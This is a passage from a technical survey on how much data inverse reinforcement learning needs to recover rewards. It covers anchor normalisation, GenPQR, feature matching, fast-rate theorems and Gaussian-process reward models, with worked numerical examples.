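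To single out one reward, the observer can normalise by giving some anchor action a₀, such as doing nothing, a reward of zero in every state. Write V̄(s, a) for the average of V over the states that follow action a. The formulas for the soft-optimal policy then give

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γV̄(s, a₀),

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) − γ(V̄(s, a) − V̄(s, a₀)).

The value of a state is therefore a discounted sum of −log π(a₀ | s) along the path the agent would follow if it always did nothing. Errors in the estimated policy add up along that path. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the estimated log-probabilities are 0.05 too high everywhere after one action and 0.05 too low everywhere after the anchor. The two values are wrong by 1.0 in opposite directions, which makes the reward wrong by about 1.9. This example is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the errors in the values cancel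 if the estimates are wrong by the same amount everywhere.

Rare actions make the policy itself harder to estimate, as with the agent that took its second option only once in 100 choices.

The same paper proposes a method called GenPQR, which first estimates the policy and then the long-run values, using any classification and regression tools, neural networks included. Its error bound collects most of the problems in one line. For N transitions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward error is at most of order

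(√C/(1 − γ)) × (b + √(k_Q/N) + √(k_π/(p_min N))).

Here k_Q and k_π measure the capacity of the value and policy classes, b is the approximation error of the value class, p_min is the probability of the rarest action in any state, and C measures how well the data cover the relevant states and actions. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by five, and offsetting this increase takes 25 times as many transitions.

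GenPQR generalises *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020), a neural method that learns the values only from transitions in which the agent took the anchor action. The 2025 paper compares the two in a simulated environment, giving both the same policy estimate. With 200 trajectories containing 311 anchor transitions, the mean squared reward error was 2.60 for Deep PQR and 0.91 for GenPQR, which uses every action. With 2,500 trajectories and 6,280 anchor transitions, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. Much of Deep PQR's need for more than 200 trajectories evidently came from how it used its data. But even GenPQR's correlation with the true reward rose only from 0.66 to 0.73 between 200 and 2,500 trajectories.

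Another simulation in the same paper suggests how much it helps to observe rewards directly. The agent had 20 actions, and GenPQR learned from 2,500 trajectories of behaviour. Adding 5,000 separate recordings of states and noisy rewards, without the actions, reduced the mean squared error from 0.443 to 0.210. Adding only 100 gave no clear gain. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of observing rewards, because the learner with 5,000 extra recordings also had three times as many trajectories in total.

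Whether the normalisation is necessary depends on the observer's goal. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also proves that every reward that fits the observed behaviour exactly gives the same difference in value between any two policies, if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. An observer who only wants to compare policies under the current dynamics can therefore use log π(a | s) as the reward and skip the normalisation, but this doesn't work for predicting behaviour under new dynamics.

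### States the expert avoids

Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to enter a certain room and never does. If its true probability of entering were above about 3%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. So with β = 1, the room is probably worth at least 3.5 less than the alternative. But the observations set no lower limit on the room's value, and a difference of 4 fits them about as well as a difference of 400.

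A network trained by maximum likelihood still assigns the room a specific reward. Training keeps lowering that reward until the model almost never enters the room, and the final value depends on the weight penalty and on when training stops. If there are more rooms beyond the first, the model stops visiting those too, so their rewards come from the network's starting weights and from what it learned about states that look similar.

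A weighted sum of features is less flexible. If the avoided rooms differ from the visited ones only in size and brightness, and the visited rooms vary enough in both to determine the two weights, the data determine the estimated reward of every room. If the weighted sum is the wrong model, these estimates may be badly wrong even though the data determine them.

This does little harm to imitation, since a copy of the expert avoids the same rooms. It matters for transfer, because if the preferred room is locked and the agent must choose between two rooms the expert always avoided, the learned reward's ranking of them has no basis in the observations.

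The constant C in GenPQR's error bound reflects this problem. It is a product of several ratios, each comparing how often the calculation uses a state or action with how often that state or action appears in the data. If the expert takes the anchor action 1% of the time in some state, the error bound grows by a factor of at least 100, and if the expert never takes it, the bound is infinite. The observer can reduce C by choosing an anchor action that the expert takes more often, but only if that action's reward is known.

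### When the dynamics are unknown

The average V̄(s, a) depends on where each action leads. An observer who is wrong about that will wrongly attribute the resulting behavior to the reward. For example, if floods have cut off a meadow but the observer's model shows the path as open, the learned reward will imply that the animals dislike the meadow.

One solution is to learn the dynamics from recordings. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) do this without interacting with the environment. They first fit a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, to transitions from any behaviour, not only the expert's. In the experiments, the world model is a set of neural networks that each predict an average next state and a spread. They then look for the reward whose soft-optimal policy in the world model makes the expert's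 trajectories most likely, improving the policy and the reward together as in guided cost learning. A penalty on states and actions where the predicted spread is large stops the policy from exploiting errors in the model.

Zeng and colleagues show that the resulting error in the likelihood depends on how wrong the world model is at the states and actions the expert visits. The model can be poor elsewhere. For a finite number of states, the number of transitions that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as

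(γ/(1 − γ))² × (state-action pairs the expert visits) × (states the expert visits) / ε²,

apart from a logarithm and constants. If the expert visits 100 states and takes two actions in each, the two counts multiply to 20,000. At 1,000 states they multiply to two million. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another factor of about 120. These are transitions for the world model. The theorem treats the expert's average behaviour as known exactly, so it does not give the number of expert trajectories.

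The experiments separate the two kinds of data fairly well, because the researchers used 5,000 expert demonstrations in each test and varied only the transitions for the world model. The "medium" set comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" from everything that policy did during training, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour. The reward was a three-layer network, and the figures are average returns over six random seeds.

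| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Behavioural cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

On HalfCheetah, better transitions raised the return from 63% to 92% of the expert's, with no change in the expert data. But on Hopper with the medium set, learning a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions, although the results vary enough across seeds that the difference may be partly noise.

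The other solution is for the learner to act and observe the results. This also addresses the compounding of errors in behavioural cloning. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, and after a mistake it loses one unit of reward per step for the rest of the run. Its average loss is about 5, compared with 0.1 if it could recover immediately. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the loss if the policy can't recover, but only doubles it if the policy can.

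A learner that practises in the environment can find out how to recover from mistakes, but in the worst case the number of interactions it needs grows exponentially with the length of the run. Starting the practice runs from states in the expert's recordings removes this exponential growth, but errors compound again under the known methods that do this. Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* that no method can avoid both problems without further assumptions. They rely on a 2024 theorem by Jia and colleagues, who constructed problems with runs of H steps, two actions, about 2^H states and up to 2^H candidate policies. To be sure of finding a policy within 1/4 of the best, any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the number of candidates, which can be about a billion at H = 30. The queries may go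 to a simulator or to an expert who reports exact long-run values, which is far more information than a recording contains.

The theorem holds even when the learner knows the true reward, so the difficulty it describes does not come from a flexible reward class. The theorem also requires an enormous number of states and an expert whose policy is not among the candidates. Few practical problems are likely to be this hard.

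Espinosa Dice and colleagues then give a condition under which errors don't compound. At the states the expert visits, the learner's class of policies must contain one that comes close to the best available improvement on its current policy. Write ε for the error of the policy search at each step, ε_Π for the largest shortfall from this condition, |R| for the number of rewards in the class and K for the number of reward updates. With unlimited expert data and the true reward in the class, the loss is at most

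H²ε + Hε_Π + H√(ln |R|/K).

The number of updates needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rewards in the class, so squaring the number of rewards only doubles the updates. But ε_Π is the worst case over every reward in the class, including strange ones that the search might pass through. Adding rewards can raise ε_Π but never lower it, so a more flexible reward class may also need a more flexible policy class.

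### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

A network with 10,000 weights may need fewer than 10,000 observations, because regularisation, meaning anything that discourages extreme or irregular solutions, can remove most of the freedom the weights seem to provide. Suppose a reward has 1,000 parameters, and behaviour responds strongly to 10 of them and hardly at all to the other 990. Each observation adds 0.2 to the curvature of the log-likelihood along each strong parameter and 0.0001 along each weak one, while a penalty on large values adds 1 along every parameter. A parameter counts as free in proportion to the share of its total curvature that comes from the data. After 100 observations, each strong parameter counts as 20/21 of a free parameter and each weak one as about 0.01, so the fit behaves as if it had about 19 free parameters. However, the estimates of the weak parameters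 stay close to zero even if the true values are not.

Geng and colleagues make a similar point about networks. They borrow a result in which the main part of the error from one round of fitting is √(2yᵀM⁻¹y/N), where y lists the N values the network has to fit and M records how similarly a very wide network treats each pair of inputs. The number of weights doesn't appear in this term. The error is small when the target changes gradually between inputs the network treats as similar, and it grows as the target becomes more irregular.

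Structure in the reward can also reduce the number of observations needed. The figure of a million observations for twenty inputs applies when the reward may depend on them in any smooth way. If the reward depends only on one weighted sum of the inputs, the smooth function to be learned has a single input. At the classical rate with s = 2, reaching 0.1 then takes about 18 direct observations, plus any needed to learn the weights. The Binaryworld reward has this form, since it depends only on how many of nine cells are blue.

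To test the effect of network size, Luo and colleagues trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters, each on 16,384 comparisons between two actions. Performance improved with size at first and eventually got worse, as the split into approximation and estimation error predicts. Between these extremes, performance was fairly flat over a broad range of sizes, and many networks came close to the best result. The true reward had ten inputs, but it was a sine wave applied to one weighted sum of their transformed values, so it was much simpler than the number of inputs suggests.

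Restrictions like these probably explain much of the success with single trajectories. In the f-IRL networks, for example, the reward depended only on the state. A reward of this kind generally cannot equal log π(a | s), the reward that would have made the method equivalent to cloning.

### Guarantees for deep reward models

Luo and colleagues also prove how fast a deep reward model can learn. The data are pairwise comparisons. Each consists of a state, two actions and a judgement about which action is better, as when people compare two answers from a language model. The theorem assumes that

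- the reward is bounded and has smoothness s in D inputs;
- the observer knows the formula that links the difference between two rewards to the probability of each judgement;
- the rewards of all actions in a state add up to zero, which fixes the level;
- the comparisons link all the actions, with no action left almost uncompared.

The squared error of the reward then falls as N^(−s/(D+2s)) for N comparisons, ignoring logarithms and constants. The exponent is half the classical one, partly because the proof accounts for the largest sampling error anywhere in the class, which shrinks only as 1/√N. A sharper proof might give a faster rate.

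The main result is about regret, which is the average reward lost by taking the action that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the one that is really best. Regret depends on how clear the preferences are. Luo and colleagues measure this with a number α between 0 and 1. The share of states in which the best action wins a comparison with probability within t of one half must be at most of order t^(α/(1−α)), so a larger α means fewer close calls. The regret is then of order

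N^(−s/((D+2s)(3−2α))).

The table shows what these rates imply for s = 2, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Goal | D = 2 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error 0.1, seeing the values directly | 32 | 10⁶ |
| Squared error 0.1, from comparisons | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Regret 0.1, very clear preferences (α near 1) | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Regret 0.1, no assumption about clarity (α = 0) | 10⁹ | 10³⁶ |

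The theorem shows that the entries for comparisons are sufficient, but the real requirement may be far smaller. A figure of 10³⁶ mainly means that the guarantee is too weak to be useful there. The network in the theorem is also impractical. For s = 2 and ten inputs, it would be about a million units wide, while the widest in the experiments had 4,096. The experiments supported the prediction about clarity. When the researchers made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons close to coin flips, regret rose and varied more from run to run.

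How much of this applies to demonstrations depends on the number of steps. The experiments had only two actions, and one of the two formulas for the judgements was the logit formula that also describes a soft-optimal agent with β = 1. Watching such an agent make a single decision therefore gives the same information as asking for a comparison. When there are more steps, the information differs because the agent's choice also reflects the value of what comes later. Luo and colleagues leave comparisons of whole trajectories to future work.

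Finite-sample guarantees exist for deep rewards learned from demonstrations, but they come with restrictions. *Deep PQR* has one for a particular network design and a known anchor action. GenPQR's bound covers networks more generally, provided that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state and that the observer can fix the average reward in each state. Both methods estimate a policy and long-run values and then calculate the reward from them, rather than fitting a reward network directly to the trajectories.

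For methods that fit a reward network, the available theory is mostly about computation. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, prove that with very wide two-layer networks their algorithm comes within ε of the best possible reward after a number of steps of order ε⁻⁸, so halving ε takes 256 times as many steps. These are optimisation steps, and repeating them on the same demonstrations adds no information about the expert. Zeng and colleagues' result is weaker for networks than for linear rewards. For networks, it shows only that the algorithm approaches a reward that small changes don't improve, which might not be the best reward in the class.

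Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories, but only for rewards that are linear in known features. They name more general reward classes as a next step. The methods that learned to run from one trajectory appear to have no comparable guarantee, so the number of trajectories they need on a new task must be found by experiment.

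## The case for rewards with a few known features

A 1/n guarantee is available when the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

The argument for linear rewards is that people often know what matters in a task without knowing how much each thing matters. The observer can therefore choose the features φ in advance and needs data only to learn the d weights θ. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where the features include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. They say they can drive competently but don't believe they could write down the right weights.

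### Matching the expert's features

Each policy has d feature totals, one per feature, found by adding up the feature along a run, discounting later steps by γ, and averaging over runs. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's average total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. Two policies with equal feature totals therefore have the same average total reward, whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and the two lists of totals are within a distance ε of each other, the average total rewards differ by at most ε.

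Abbeel and Ng's algorithm refines Ng and Russell's third algorithm, which adds a policy to its pool in each round. Abbeel and Ng's version chooses the weights under which the expert outscores every policy in the pool by the widest margin, and it stops when that margin falls to ε. When it stops, a random mixture of at most d + 1 of the policies comes within ε of the expert's totals. The learner draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

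The algorithm uses the expert's trajectories only to estimate d averages. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner earns within ε of the expert's reward if

n ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2d/δ).

This count does not depend on the number of states. One of their test grids had 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each 16 × 16 block. Without features, the count can depend on the number of states. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a sample complexity of order S² log(SA), for S states and A actions, for a method that treats every state separately. For this grid, S² is about 270 million. That method has a different goal, which is to find a reward that generates a policy meeting the conditions for optimality under the true transition probabilities, so the ratio of the two counts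 does not exactly measure how much data features save.

The number of features, d, matters less than Abbeel and Ng's formula suggests. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire prove a bound on the sample size that grows only with the logarithm of d. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the error in the reward cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature total. The sample therefore has to be large enough to estimate all d totals accurately, and the size needed grows slowly with d. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

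Syed and Schapire also show that prior knowledge can replace some of the data. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst relative to the expert. If the learner knows that speed is good and collisions are bad, and some policy is faster than the expert and collides less, that policy is better under every set of weights the opponent may choose, so the learner can outperform the expert. With no expert trajectories, the method returns the policy with the best worst-case reward.

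### From matching to a convex loss

Many policies can share the same feature totals, so matching the expert's totals is not enough to predict what the expert will do in a given state. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, picks the matching policy with the highest causal entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each action is given what the agent knows at the time. The model therefore doesn't assume that the agent can choose how chance events turn out.

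The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each matching condition. With the multipliers fixed, the best policy maximises a weighted sum of features plus β times entropy, so it is the soft-optimal policy for a linear reward, and the multipliers are the reward weights. The right weights are those that minimise

L(θ) = J(θ) − θ·φ̂.

Here φ̂ is the list of the expert's average feature totals, and J(θ) is the highest average reward plus entropy bonus that any policy can achieve with weights θ. Researchers call this the min-max loss because the learner looks for the reward that minimises a maximum over policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that generative adversarial imitation learning has the same basis.

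The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For any one policy, the average reward plus entropy bonus is a straight-line function of the weights. J is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of straight-line functions is always convex. Subtracting the straight-line function θ·φ̂ keeps it convex. With a neural network, the loss is still convex in the rewards but not in the network's weights, because the rewards are no longer straight-line functions of the weights.

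The slope of the loss is the learned policy's feature totals minus the expert's, so the two match where the loss is lowest. For the two-action agent, with β = 1 and a single feature that marks the first action, the loss is the negative log-likelihood per choice.

### The fast-rate theorem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask how close the weights that minimise this loss on n trajectories come to θ*, the weights that would minimise it with unlimited data. They assume that

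- the learner knows the dynamics and β, which is above zero;
- the n trajectories are independent and have H steps each;
- the features are known, and the list of feature totals for a run has length at most B;
- the list of weights has length at most W;
- every change in the weights changes the behaviour.

They do not assume that the expert is soft-optimal for any reward in the class, that it visits every state, or that there are finitely many states and actions.

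The last assumption in the list concerns the information matrix, which is the curvature of the loss at θ*. Write gₜ for the list that gives, for each feature, how much more of it the agent can expect from step t onwards because of the action it took, compared with the average over its policy. The information matrix is

Λ = (1/β) Σₜ (average of gₜgₜᵀ).

For the two-action agent, g is 1 − p after the first action and −p after the second, and its average square is p(1 − p). No action can change the weather, so a feature that records only the weather has g = 0, and an observer cannot learn its weight from any amount of data. The matrix has the same blind directions for all values of the weights, so an observer who knows the dynamics can find these directions before collecting any data. The theorem then applies to the remaining directions.

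Two more quantities enter the result. One is λ, the smallest eigenvalue of Λ, which measures the information in the weakest direction. The other is the effective dimension,

d_eff = trace(ΣΛ⁻¹),

where Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals from run to run. In each direction it divides the noise in the expert's totals by the strength with which behaviour responds to the weights, and then it adds up the results.

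The theorem states that, for large enough n and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned weights θ̂ satisfy

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΛ(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ d_eff log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²),

apart from constant factors. The second result concerns the trajectory divergence, which is the average, over the expert's runs, of the log of each run's probability under the expert divided by its probability under the learned policy. (Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The learned policy's divergence exceeds that of the best reward in the class by at most the same bound divided by β. For a sense of scale, predicting 67% for an agent that picks its first action 73% of the time gives a divergence of about 0.01.

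The leading term is simplest when the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class and both the starting state and the transitions are deterministic. Then d_eff = βd, and the average excess divergence is about

d/(2n).

Getting the excess down to 0.01 therefore takes 50 trajectories per weight, or about 500 for d = 10 and 50,000 for d = 1,000. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are or how long each run is.

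However, d/(2n) describes large samples, and the theorem holds only above a minimum n of order

(B_g log(1/δ)/(βλ)) × max(B_g d_eff/β, B).

B_g is an upper bound on the length of the sum of the gₜ along a run. It is 2B for deterministic dynamics and can be as large as 2HB otherwise. With ten features, β = 1, B = 1, deterministic dynamics and 95% probability, λ can be at most 0.1. The constants in the proof put the minimum at about 30,000 trajectories for λ = 0.1 and about 300,000 for λ = 0.01. A second version of the theorem has no minimum but multiplies the bound on the excess divergence by up to 1 + 2B_gW/β, which is 21 in this example if the weights have length at most 5. The figure of 500 is therefore a large-sample estimate, not a guarantee. Constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, so the approximation behind it may become accurate with far fewer trajectories than these minimums,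 but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave experiments that would show where to future work.

### Why the error falls as 1/n

The expert's data enter the loss only through the averages φ̂, so sampling error changes the slope of the loss slightly but not its curvature. With n independent runs, the change in slope is of order 1/√n, and the minimum shifts by about Λ⁻¹ times that change. The excess loss depends on the product of the slope change and the shift, which is of order 1/n. Averaged over samples, this product gives a weighted squared error of d_eff/n, and the excess loss is half of that.

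The proof needs another step because the bowl's curvature varies. If the bowl flattened quickly near θ*, a small tilt could move the bottom a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule this out by showing that moving the weights a distance x changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most exp(B_g x/β). For the two-action agent, B_g is 1. Moving the reward difference from 1 to 2 lowers the curvature from 0.197 to 0.105, a factor of 1.9, while the bound allows 2.7. The minimum sample size is the amount of data needed for the estimate to land close enough to θ* for the curvature to be nearly constant.

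They also prove a lower bound that holds even if the observer already knows that the true weights lie in some small region. However small the region, once n is large enough, every estimation method has a weighted squared error of at least cβd/n, with probability at least one half, for some weights in the region. The proof uses at least 8^d candidate rewards that are so close together that n trajectories carry too little information to tell them apart.

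When the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class and the dynamics are deterministic, the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants and logarithms, so no other method can improve on the 1/n rate or the dependence on d. But the constants are far apart, with c about 0.00014 in the proof, so the lower bound confirms how the error scales but gives little indication of how many trajectories are needed. When the dynamics are random, d_eff can exceed βd, and the bounds may not match.

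### Rates for different goals

The new rate looks much better than the 1/√n rate of earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, partly because the guarantees bound different quantities. The table evaluates the formulas for two different numbers of features. The first two rows are for a loss of at most 10% of the largest possible reward, with 95% probability. The second row doubles the number of features so that weights can have either sign, and leaves out computational errors.

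| Result | Quantity | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Reward lost relative to the expert | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire | Reward lost relative to the expert | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, leading term | Average excess divergence of 0.01 | 500 | 50,000 |

With 1,000 features, Syed and Schapire's older bound requires fewer trajectories than the new approximation. Matching an expert's reward to within 10% is easier than reproducing the probability of everything it does.

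Converting the divergence into lost reward removes most of the apparent advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that bounds the lost reward by roughly the square root of the divergence times a measure of how much the expert's choices vary in value. If the divergence falls as 1/n, the lost reward therefore falls as 1/√n. It falls faster only if the expert hardly varies its actions, or varies them only between equally good options.

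A direct bound on the reward lost also covers some cases where the divergence stays large. Suppose a driver alternates between two equally good lanes in a pattern that no reward in the class reproduces. The learned policy will never predict the pattern, but it can still drive as well as the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove such a bound for the min-max approach if the true reward is linear in the features. Apart from a bias proportional to β, the reward lost depends only on the error in the expert's feature averages.

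### Missing and redundant features

All these results depend on having the right features. If the true reward differs from the nearest weighted sum of the features by up to ε_R in some state, Syed and Schapire's bound on the reward lost stays at or above 2ε_R/(1 − γ), however many trajectories the observer collects. With ε_R = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is at least 10, and the largest possible total reward is 100. The 2026 theorem still holds when the class doesn't contain the true reward, but it shows only that the learned reward approaches the best one in the class.

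That reward can be useless even when it matches the expert's average feature totals perfectly. Suppose each run takes the expert past four rooms in a fixed order: one small and dark, one large and dark, one small and bright, and one large and bright. The expert likes rooms that are large or bright but not both. It enters each of those two rooms with probability 73% and each of the others with probability 27%. The observer uses three features, which count the rooms entered, the large rooms entered and the bright rooms entered. The expert's totals average 2, 1 and 1. Setting all three weights to zero predicts a 50% chance of entering each room, which gives the same average totals, so zero weights minimize the loss.

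The divergence from the expert is then 0.44 per run and stays at that level. If entering a liked room earns 1 and entering a disliked one earns -1, the expert averages 0.92 per run and the learned policy averages zero. Adding a feature for rooms that are both large and bright removes the error. With four weights, the excess divergence is about 0.02 after 100 runs.

This suggests including any feature that might matter, since at a target of 0.01 each one requires only about 50 more trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the features can come from a pretrained representation instead of a hand-written list. In that case, d is the representation's number of outputs, and n does not include the data used to train it.

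Redundant features reduce the accuracy of the weights more than that of the predictions. Suppose two features nearly always rise and fall together, such as a car's speed and its engine noise. Say each run carries information of 0.2 about one combination of the two weights and 0.0002 about another, with β = 1. After 500 runs the standard errors are about 0.1 and 3.2. The two combinations contribute equally to the excess divergence, because an error in the second hardly changes the behaviour. But the observer still can't tell whether the driver likes speed or noise, which matters if the reward is to guide an electric car. Weak directions also raise the minimum sample size in proportion to 1/λ. Dynamics that separate the two features could reduce the uncertainty much faster than more runs of the same kind.

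### When copying the policy does as well

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the dynamics, but its rate is no better than that of behavioural cloning, which doesn't use them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that Foster and colleagues obtained the same order, d/n, for cloning with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to normalisation. The better choice is the method whose reward or policy class describes the expert with fewer parameters.

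Suppose a delivery driver faces the same 100 two-way choices on every run. A policy that treats each choice separately has 100 parameters, so by the d/(2n) formula it takes about 5,000 runs to bring the excess divergence down to 0.01. If the driver is weighing five known features, such as tolls and distance, a reward with one weight per feature takes about 250 runs. Another driver might turn left 60% of the time at every junction out of habit. A policy with one parameter describes this habit and takes about 50 runs to learn, but a reward built from tolls and distances would wrongly predict that the driver's choices vary from junction to junction.

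Cloning also doesn't have to solve the decision problem, and a wrong model of the dynamics cannot distort its result. Its main weakness is that errors compound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie showing that, for continuous actions such as steering angles, the errors of cloning and similar methods grow exponentially with the length of the run in the worst case. The min-max approach avoids this if the true reward is in the class and the feature averages are accurate, because the learner uses the dynamics to predict where its actions lead.

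### When the dynamics are random

The min-max loss is less efficient when dynamics are random because it averages everything that happened to the expert, including luck. Suppose an animal chooses one of two patches on each run, and the reward is the number of berries it finds. The first patch yields one more berry on average, and with β = 1 the animal chooses it 73% of the time. The weather also changes the number of berries in the same way for both patches, with a standard deviation of 1. The choice contributes 0.197 to the variance of the total and the weather contributes 1. For a reward with a single weight, the effective dimension is 1.197/0.197, or about 6, so the observer needs about six times as many runs as with deterministic yields.

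Maximum likelihood avoids this loss, because it uses only the animal's choices and ignores how many berries it found. Its effective dimension is d for any expert that is soft-optimal for a reward in the class. The two approaches are equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic. In general,

β × (negative log-likelihood) = min-max loss + Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − average V over next states).

Each term in the sum measures how lucky the agent was in the state it reached. These terms average to zero over unlimited data but not over a finite sample, and adding them cancels the noise in the min-max loss that comes from this luck.

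The drawback is that the negative log-likelihood may no longer be convex in the weights, because it subtracts an average of V, which is itself convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states x and y, two actions a and b, and β = 1. The agent starts in x. Action a leads to y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns θ_x in x and θ_y in y, and action b earns nothing. Suppose the observer sees one run, in which the agent takes b, lands in y and takes a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2). At their midpoint, (−1, 3), it is 1.64. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so a downhill search is not guaranteed to find the best weights.

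If only the starting state is random, fitting the model from the recorded starting states makes the likelihood convex again and gives the observer both advantages. This does not work when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound of order d/n, up to logarithms, that holds for maximum likelihood at every sample size, but it assumes that the observer has found the best weights. If no reward in the class fits exactly, the bound also depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities that the expert and the best reward give to any run, and this ratio can be infinite. It is still unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute under random transitions, even for problems with few states.

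## The case for smooth rewards with a kernel or basis

An observer who can't list the right features may still assume that similar states have similar rewards. Watching the agent in one state then gives information about neighbouring states, even if no weighted sum of the original features could reproduce the reward. This assumption requires less knowledge than a list of features, and learning a reward with it can take far less data than learning one with no restrictions. The reduction depends on how smooth the reward is.

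### Kernels and length scales

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives the rewards of any set of states a joint bell-shaped distribution, and a function called the kernel sets the covariance of each pair. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where x and x′ are the feature values of two states, τ is the typical size of a reward, and ℓ is the length scale. States much closer together than ℓ have nearly equal rewards, and states several length scales apart have almost unrelated ones.

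Suppose the observer knows the rewards u at m states. Let K be the table of covariances among those states, and let k* list their covariances with a new state. The new state's reward then has

mean = k*ᵀK⁻¹u,

variance = τ² − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*.

The mean is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each known state. Far from every known state, the mean returns to zero and the standard deviation to τ.

For example, an animal forages in patches along a river. At one patch it stops to feed 73 times in 100 and otherwise walks past. If walking past is worth zero and neither choice affects what happens later, the patch has a reward of about 1.0, with a standard error of 0.23. The table shows what this implies, with τ = 1, about the rewards of two patches where nobody has watched the animal, given as means plus or minus one standard deviation.

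| Length scale | Patch 1 km away | Patch 3 km away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 0.13 ± 0.99 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |
| 1 km | 0.57 ± 0.81 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |
| 3 km | 0.90 ± 0.39 | 0.57 ± 0.81 |

With the shortest length scale, 100 choices at one patch give almost no information about a patch 1 km away, but with the longest, they remove most of the uncertainty about it.

The length scale therefore largely determines the sample size. If the observed patches are one length scale apart, the standard deviation halfway between two of them is about 0.24, hardly more than the 0.22 at a patch observed on its own. Covering 10 km of river at this spacing takes 21 patches, or 2,100 choices, if the length scale is 0.5 km, and about five patches, or 500 choices, if it is 3 km. As with other smooth functions, the number of choices needed grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on.

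### Fitting the reward and the kernel together

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees actions and not the rewards u. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, therefore treat u as unknowns. Their algorithm starts by choosing m inducing points, which are the states whose rewards it will fit directly. These are the states on the expert's paths plus some random ones. It then repeats four steps:

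1. Fill in the rewards of all other states with the formula for the mean, ignoring the variance.
2. Find the soft-optimal policy for these rewards, with β = 1, and add up the log-probabilities Q(s, a) − V(s) of the expert's actions.
3. Add a score for how plausible u is under the kernel. Apart from a constant, the score is −½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K|, where |K| is the determinant of K.
4. Adjust u and the kernel's parameters together to raise the total.

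The data influence the length scale through the plausibility score. If two patches 1 km apart both have a reward of 1, the score is 0.61 for a length scale of 3 km and −0.87 for 0.5 km. If their rewards are 1 and −1, the scores are −17.4 and −1.15, respectively. A long length scale therefore scores higher when neighbouring patches have similar rewards and much lower when their rewards differ. But two patches with matching rewards favour the longer scale by a factor of only about four, so with little data the result depends heavily on the observer's prior assumptions about length scales.

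Levine and colleagues give each feature its own length scale. A feature that doesn't affect the reward can be given a very long one, which in effect removes it, and a penalty encourages this. The score rises without limit if all the length scales grow and the rewards shrink to zero, so they also penalize kernels that make any two inducing points almost perfectly dependent. The search for the best u and kernel can still stop at a local maximum, and for one of their kernels they had to restart it from several random points.

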